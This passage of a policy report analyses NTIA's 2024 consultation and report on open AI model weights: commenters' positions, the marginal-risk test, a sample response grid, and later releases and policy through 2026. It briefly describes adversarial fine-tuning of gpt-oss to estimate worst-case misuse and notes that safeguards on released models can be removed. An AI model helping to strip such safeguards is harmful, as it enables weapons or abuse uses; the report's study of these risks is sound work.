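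Thorn, a nonprofit that develops technology to combat child sexual abuse, also favoured stronger checks. The harm was already happening, and NTIA found that open image models had made it cheap and easy to produce realistic abuse images in numbers that could overwhelm the police and online platforms. It concluded that these models had increased the risk beyond that of closed models and older technology.

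### Opponents of limits outside industry

Many groups that don't sell models also opposed broad limits. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, Stanford HAI (2024), and researchers at Princeton filed a comment asking NTIA to consider the marginal risk of open models and listing the benefits of such models for innovation, transparency and competition. Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, and the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, drafted a letter that the Open Source Initiative joined.

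*Civil Society Letter on Openness for NTIA Process* (2024) argued that policy should rest on "clear evidence of marginal risks". It said, for instance, that anyone who claims open models make disinformation easier should compare them with closed image generators such as DALL-E 3. CDT (2024) argued against broad regulation in a separate comment.

Some of these groups distrusted the large technology companies but reached the same conclusions. New America's Open Technology Institute, part of a Washington think tank, wanted open models to offset the power of a few companies with closed ones. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, thought open weights might allow more independent evaluation. EleutherAI, a nonprofit laboratory that trains open models, called restrictions a costly measure with comparatively little benefit. It also valued being able to search training data for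 signs that a model was unsafe for a particular use.

The groups outside industry were not all fully independent of it. Microsoft disclosed in its footnotes that it sponsored the Open Source Initiative and the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose release guidelines Microsoft and Meta each recommended to NTIA. Sponsorship does not show that a company dictated anyone's views, and the academics had published their argument about marginal risk before the docket opened. Still, NTIA heard much the same case from companies and some of their usual critics, which probably made it more persuasive than if either group had made it alone.

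### Was the evidence missing?

Evidence of the gravest dangers was largely lacking. OpenAI, which had a commercial reason to claim otherwise, told NTIA that there was not yet enough evidence to rule out catastrophic risks from more advanced systems or to be certain that they were imminent. Its own study of whether GPT-4 could help someone create a biological threat had found no significant marginal risk. NTIA concluded that no current model, open or closed, gave more help with weapons of mass destruction than information already on the internet. After the report came out, Public Knowledge, a consumer rights group, said that many of the justifications offered for restrictions lacked concrete evidence.

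However, the argument that evidence was missing was wrong as a general claim about open models, because there was good evidence of harm from sexual images of children and of people who had not consented. Commenters who made the argument were usually thinking of weapons and cyberattacks, but a reader of some of the shorter comments could easily have missed the exception for sexual images.

Requiring evidence before restricting models, as BSA and others wanted, could mean waiting until the first serious accident provides it. NTIA acknowledged that researchers mostly study models that are already public and learn relatively little from them about the next, more capable release, so the evidence for a restriction "might arise only after" a dangerous model is out.

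When considering whether to restrict weights, NTIA used the usual baseline and counted a risk as marginal only if it went beyond the risk from open models already released. This makes sense for a single decision, since withholding a model achieves little if an equally dangerous one is freely available. But each release raises the baseline for the next, so a series of models could each pass the test by adding only a small risk and together add a large one.

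Opponents of limits replied that restrictions also prevent evidence from being gathered, because outside researchers need weights to study how models fail. The solution is to test models before release. Closed models can give early warning of what open ones will soon do, and a developer can attack its own model before anyone else has it. The lack of evidence was therefore a good reason not to ban the open models of 2024, but it gave little support for promising, as Databricks wanted, that developers could always release frontier weights.

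### Later tests and later releases

OpenAI ran a test of this kind in August 2025, before releasing its two open-weight gpt-oss models. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace and colleagues (2025) simulated a well-equipped attacker by training gpt-oss to be as capable as possible at dangerous tasks in biology and cybersecurity. The altered model still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company rated below its "High" risk level in both fields. It may have been slightly more capable in biology than other open models.

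The result supports releasing that model, though the company was judging its own product. It also shows how pre-release testing can answer the objection about timing. The problem of the rising baseline remains, because one of the reassuring comparisons was with open models already in circulation. A finding about one 2025 model is also little evidence about stronger successors.

Researchers have also made some progress on safeguards that survive release. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text about dangerous biology from a model's training data, so the model never learned it. The model withstood a far larger amount of hostile fine-tuning than models protected by earlier methods, though it could still use such information when a user supplied it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio and colleagues, still described much the same basic problems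 as commenters had in 2024: released models are hard to recall, their safeguards can be removed, and their use goes unmonitored.

OpenAI's and Meta's approaches to releasing weights have since become more alike. The gpt-oss models were OpenAI's first open-weight language models since GPT-2, although it kept its most capable models closed. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in July 2025 that the company would have to be careful about what it open-sourced, and in April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark without releasing the weights. Both changes are consistent with what the companies had told NTIA, since each had reserved the right to decide model by model whether to release weights.

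Commercial alliances have shifted too. a16z, Hugging Face and IBM signed a later open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, which called on the United States to lead in open-weight AI. According to *The U.S. should build open models, not ban them*, by the venture capital firm Foundation Capital, OpenAI and Google signed soon afterwards, leaving Anthropic as the only major AI company that had not. The letter's signatories also called "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models" a legitimate concern, to be handled through targeted legal and commercial measures.

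## NTIA's July 2024 report, compared with what industry asked for

NTIA sent its report to the White House in late July 2024, according to Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House*, and published it on 30 July. It advised the government to leave open weights unrestricted for now, watch the risks much more closely, and keep the option of restricting them later. Opponents of limits got the immediate result they wanted but not everything else they had asked for, and some of NTIA's reasons differed from theirs.

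### The test for a marginal risk

NTIA counted a risk only if open weights added to it, and it treated benefits in the same way. A risk or benefit had to meet three conditions:

1. It is larger when the weights of a dual-use foundation model are public than when the developer keeps them.
2. It is larger than the risk or benefit from other technologies, such as search engines, and from AI models outside the order's definition.
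3. It comes from future releases, over and above what open models already in circulation bring.

NTIA applied the condition about future releases mainly to decisions on restricting weights. It warned against reading the condition as permission to release an unsafe model whenever an equally unsafe one exists.

Read strictly, the condition about other AI models excludes fake sexual images, because the generators that make them are smaller than the order's minimum size. NTIA discussed these images anyway, but used the generators' size as an argument against restriction, since a rule for dual-use models would not cover them. The clearest evidence of damage therefore did little to strengthen the case for limits.

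NTIA found that risks meeting all three conditions were hard to assess. It concluded that models were changing too fast for anyone to say whether open weights brought more marginal risk than benefit, so it did not conclude that they were safe.

### Restrict, monitor or promote

NTIA compared three government policies: restricting the weights of some dual-use models, monitoring the field and preparing to respond, and accepting open release and perhaps promoting it.

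Restriction could mean a ban on publishing certain weights, export controls, compulsory staged release, or a rule that an agency must approve a model's licence before publication. NTIA thought limits on models trained on biological data might make weapons harder to design, and limits on the most advanced models might keep rival countries from building on them. But it expected limits to slow safety research and push talent and investment into more permissive countries, and it expected the danger to remain if other governments did not follow. Some commenters, including CDT, also argued that the First Amendment protects the publication of weights. NTIA left that question open and cited an article on the legal site Lawfare that took the opposite view.

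Accepting or promoting openness would burden developers least, and it might help academics, who had fallen behind companies in AI research. But a hands-off government would learn less about the risks as they developed. If a model could create new biological or cyber threats, people ranging from foreign officials to amateurs could use it.

NTIA chose monitoring, though it acknowledged that this would cost the government money, burden companies (especially small ones) and possibly expose trade secrets. Monitoring would give officials time to hire experts and let them target particular dangers. NTIA also argued that a ban on publishing weights would "limit the crucial evidence-gathering" needed for later decisions. This argument is only partly convincing, because closed models would still be available for testing.

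The choice depended more on who should bear the burden of proof. NTIA said the evidence was not enough to show either that restrictions were appropriate or that they never would be. It wrote that restrictions "should require significant evidence of risk", because they would heavily burden open development. On this point it agreed with BSA and the other opponents of limits. With so little evidence, an agency could instead have asked developers to show that a release was safe.

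### Collect, evaluate and act

In the report's *Recommendations* chapter, NTIA conceded that the government lacked the capacity to monitor and respond to many of the risks. Much of the programme it proposed was meant to build that capacity.

Under NTIA's plan, the government would begin by collecting evidence. It would fund research, standardise audits, and require them where appropriate and where it had the authority, especially for closed models more capable than the open ones. It would also write criteria for which models need testing before a developer releases the weights, and publish the results as far as possible. For each risk, including unlikely ones, it would keep a list of warning signs, a threshold for each, and a list of possible responses.

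Evaluating the evidence meant comparing the warning signs with the thresholds and measuring the policymaking runway, the time that open models take to catch up with closed ones. For example, a closed model might show in January that it can break into well-defended computer systems unaided. If open models usually catch up in nine months, officials have until about October to strengthen the systems most at risk or limit the release of open models with this ability, because a later limit would achieve much less.

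Under NTIA's plan, the government would act if the marginal risks came to "substantially outweigh" the marginal benefits. It could require a licence before release, allow public access only through a hosted service, or order hosting sites to keep restricted weights off their platforms. NTIA thought the legal authority might come from existing export law or from Congress, but did not examine the question in detail. It also wanted officials to consider measures that don't restrict the weights, such as better filters for phishing emails and controls on dangerous physical materials.

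### One cell of the sample grid

NTIA ended the report with an example table of how an agency might turn warning signs into a decision. The table covers the risk that AI enables more people to build a weapon. Its columns show how much training a person would need, and its rows show how easily they could get the materials.

| Source of materials | Average person | Bachelor's degree or hobbyist | Master's degree | Doctorate |
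|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local shop or internet search | 1, 2 or 3 | 1, 2 or 3 | 1, 2 or 3 | 2 or 3 |
| Specialist supplier, no legal restrictions | 1, 2 or 3 | 1, 2 or 3 | 1 or 2 | 2 |
| Specialist supplier, light regulation | 1, 2 or 3 | 1, 2 or 3 | 1 or 2 | 0 |
| Specialist supplier, heavy regulation | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The numbers stand for possible responses:

- 0: do nothing.
- 1: limit the release of weights, and the use of closed models, for certain kinds of model.
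- 2: make certain materials harder to obtain.
- 3: add security checks when customers fine-tune closed models on sensitive data, such as biological or chemical data.

Suppose testers find that someone with a specialised master's degree could use a language model to make a weapon from legally unrestricted materials sold by a specialist supplier. The entry for that case is "1 or 2", so officials may restrict the models or the materials. If they regulate the suppliers heavily, the case moves to the bottom row, where the entry for the same person is 0 and the weights can stay public. If models then improve until an average person could make the weapon with one, the only response left in that row is to restrict the models, since the materials are already tightly controlled.

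Restricting models is an option in 11 of the grid's 16 cells, so NTIA was serious about keeping restriction available, but the count is not evidence of how likely the agency thought restriction was. NTIA offered the grid to illustrate a process, not to propose thresholds.

### Requests and results

BSA had asked for no restrictions and for policy grounded in marginal risk, and it got both for the time being. Databricks had wanted the government to allow open weights even for the most capable models, but NTIA made no such promise and explicitly preserved the option of restricting "certain future classes of model weights". NTIA also went beyond BSA's advice to wait until officials understood the marginal risk better. It wanted the government to actively collect the evidence, by compulsion if necessary.

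NTIA's support for compulsory audits conflicted with Meta's opposition to "hard law at this time", although NTIA aimed the audits mainly at closed models. Its call for testing criteria was much closer to what OpenAI and Microsoft had asked for, since both had proposed assessing models before release.

On compute thresholds, SIIA and the Chamber of Commerce won about half the argument. NTIA agreed that any numerical measure goes out of date as methods improve. Its example was Meta's Llama 3 8B, whose 8 billion parameters put it below the order's floor of tens of billions. On a number of benchmarks it nevertheless outperformed Llama 2 70B, an older model well above the floor. NTIA still thought the number of training operations useful as "a first step to distinguish models that deserve further scrutiny". (In the same passage it confused total operations with operations per second, as the Chamber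 had.)

The Llama example also weakened the case for the Chamber's request that NTIA keep the order's definition of a dual-use model. NTIA listed ten factors that officials should consider, including training data, tested capabilities and the number of people using a model. It noted that as small models improved, officials might have reason to widen the threshold because the models would be more dangerous, or to narrow it because nobody could enforce a rule against so many developers. NTIA did not commit to the narrow, stable definition the associations had asked for.

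CCIA had asked the government not to favour open or closed models, but NTIA favoured open ones in two ways. It suggested subsidies, and named as a promising example the National AI Research Resource, a proposed programme to give researchers computing power and other support. It also directed its strongest audit proposal at closed models. This suited Meta better than companies that kept their best models closed, and CCIA had members of both kinds.

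ITI and SIIA did better with their argument for shared responsibility. NTIA wrote that in many cases the most effective way to reduce risk would be "downstream of the model weights", meaning among the people and companies that adapt or use a model. But it cited neither association for this view, citing instead an essay by the academics Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor.

### Whose comments NTIA used

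NTIA wrote that it based its findings "in large part" on the comments and its meetings with outsiders. The report's endnotes give some idea of which comments it used and for what purpose.

NTIA quoted 17 comments to show that commenters generally accepted the marginal-risk test. About half came from companies and trade associations, including Meta, Microsoft, BSA and the Chamber. Most of the others came from academics and nonprofits, including the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which wanted stronger checks. GitHub, a code-hosting company owned by Microsoft, came especially close to NTIA's conclusion when it wrote that the available evidence "does not substantiate government restrictions". NTIA agreed that the evidence at the time did not justify restrictions, but it would not extend that conclusion to future models.

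NTIA drew on a similar mix of sources elsewhere. It quoted SIIA, CCIA, Google and Intel alongside the Future of Life Institute on openness as a matter of degree, and also cited two papers from 2023, before the consultation began. It quoted Databricks and the National Association of Manufacturers on the drawbacks of restriction, but also EleutherAI, CDT and the Stanford and Princeton researchers. It even used an industry comment, Google's warning that open models might accelerate harms such as deepfakes, to support its case against promoting openness. CCIA was the only source for a minor note on how open models are easier to understand and test.

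In the notes to its recommendations, NTIA cited only two comments, one from CDT and one from RAND, a policy research organisation, and none from a company or trade association. This suggests that industry had little influence on the recommendations but does not prove it, because officials do not footnote everything that persuades them, and the notes may not mention private meetings.

The Johns Hopkins centre's comment is better evidence that NTIA could have reached its conclusion without industry lobbying. The centre was one of the commenters most worried about open weights, and it called the biological risks grave. Yet it told NTIA that it was not suggesting export controls on dual-use models "today". It wanted the government to prepare such controls in case they became necessary, which is close to what NTIA recommended.

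Parts of the government were also sympathetic to openness. The federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency told NTIA in May 2024 that responsibly developed open models were likely to be less prone overall to harm and misuse than models the public cannot audit. In July, staff at the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, published an article on the potential value of open weights, and NTIA quoted it.

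A quotation in an endnote doesn't prove that a comment changed the outcome. Stronger evidence would be a request that only industry made and that NTIA then adopted, but such a request is hard to find in the report. NTIA mostly declined the requests that were most specific to particular companies or associations, such as Databricks' request for a promise on frontier models and CCIA's request for neutrality.

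### How commenters received the report

Commenters whose position had prevailed welcomed the report and tended to stress the parts they liked. BSA's short statement, *NTIA Report Recognizes Role of Open-Source AI* (2024), praised NTIA for recognising the importance of open models and did not mention audits or future limits. IBM's research director, Darío Gil, told Nextgov that the report should speed up investment in open-source AI.

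Public Knowledge called the recommendation to preserve openness "an important policy landmark" and credited contributions from industry, academia and civil society. It also welcomed the monitoring, having asked NTIA for rules that could change with the technology. New America's Open Technology Institute's *NTIA’s Report Rightly Recognizes Open Foundation Models’ Importance to America’s Economy* (2024) approved of the focus on marginal risk and the call to collect evidence, and noted that evidence of such risks was still uncertain.

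NTIA encouraged the favourable reading by describing the recommendations in its press release as "embracing openness" (NTIA, 2024), a warmer phrase than the report's finding on the evidence would suggest. Its fact sheet, published the same day, gave more space to the monitoring programme and listed restrictions on access to models among the possible responses (NTIA, 2024).

### What became of the advice

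The advice had no legal force, and the administration that had asked for it left office less than six months later. Shortly before the handover in January 2025, the Commerce Department issued an export rule, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. The rule controlled exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models but exempted openly published weights, which was consistent with NTIA's advice. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, and in May the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the export rule too.

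In July 2025 the Trump administration published *America's AI Action Plan*, which encouraged open-weight models and left developers to decide whether to release weights. This was closer to Meta's position than NTIA's report had been. The plan also gave NTIA the new task of bringing people together to help smaller businesses adopt open models. In effect, the administration chose to promote openness, an option NTIA had considered and rejected as a complete policy.

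Some monitoring has continued. The Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which has tested open-weight models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. These tests provide part of the evidence NTIA wanted the government to collect. It remains unclear whether any agency has set thresholds and responses for that evidence, as in the sample grid.

NTIA's 2024 advice did not settle the question of limits, which returned in 2026. In the September 2026 edition of *The State of Open Source AI*, Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, wrote that in the previous six weeks Washington had "debated a ban and declined it". Mozilla campaigns for open models, so its wording is not neutral.

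### A shorter runway

NTIA wrote in its report that open models would probably match closed ones "within months or years", and it quoted several estimates from the docket without choosing one. The Center for AI Policy, which wanted limits, put the gap at about a year and a half. Unlearn.AI, a company, put it at six months to a year. Stability AI, which released open models, said the gap had shrunk from about 28 months to between eight and ten. The 28-month figure treated GPT-2 as a closed model, although OpenAI had published its weights. Meta thought no general estimate was possible, and EleutherAI said much depended on whether a few rich funders kept paying for open models.

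By late 2026, most estimates of the lag between open-weight and proprietary models were shorter. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counted the days open-weight models took to reach scores set earlier by proprietary ones. On 3 December, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 177. Mozilla estimated a lag of about 4.4 months from the length of the tasks models could complete. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, found a longer gap in cybersecurity. A government that relied on a general score might therefore misjudge how long it had to prepare for a particular danger.

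These figures are measured from when closed models reached a score in public tests, so officials who test a model before its release gain some extra time. Three months is still very little, given that NTIA needed almost all of the 270 days Biden's order gave it to produce its advice. Kimi's lead over Ergo also strengthens BSA's earlier argument about foreign developers, because an American limit on publishing weights would apply to Amazon's model but not to the Chinese one, which is closer to the frontier.
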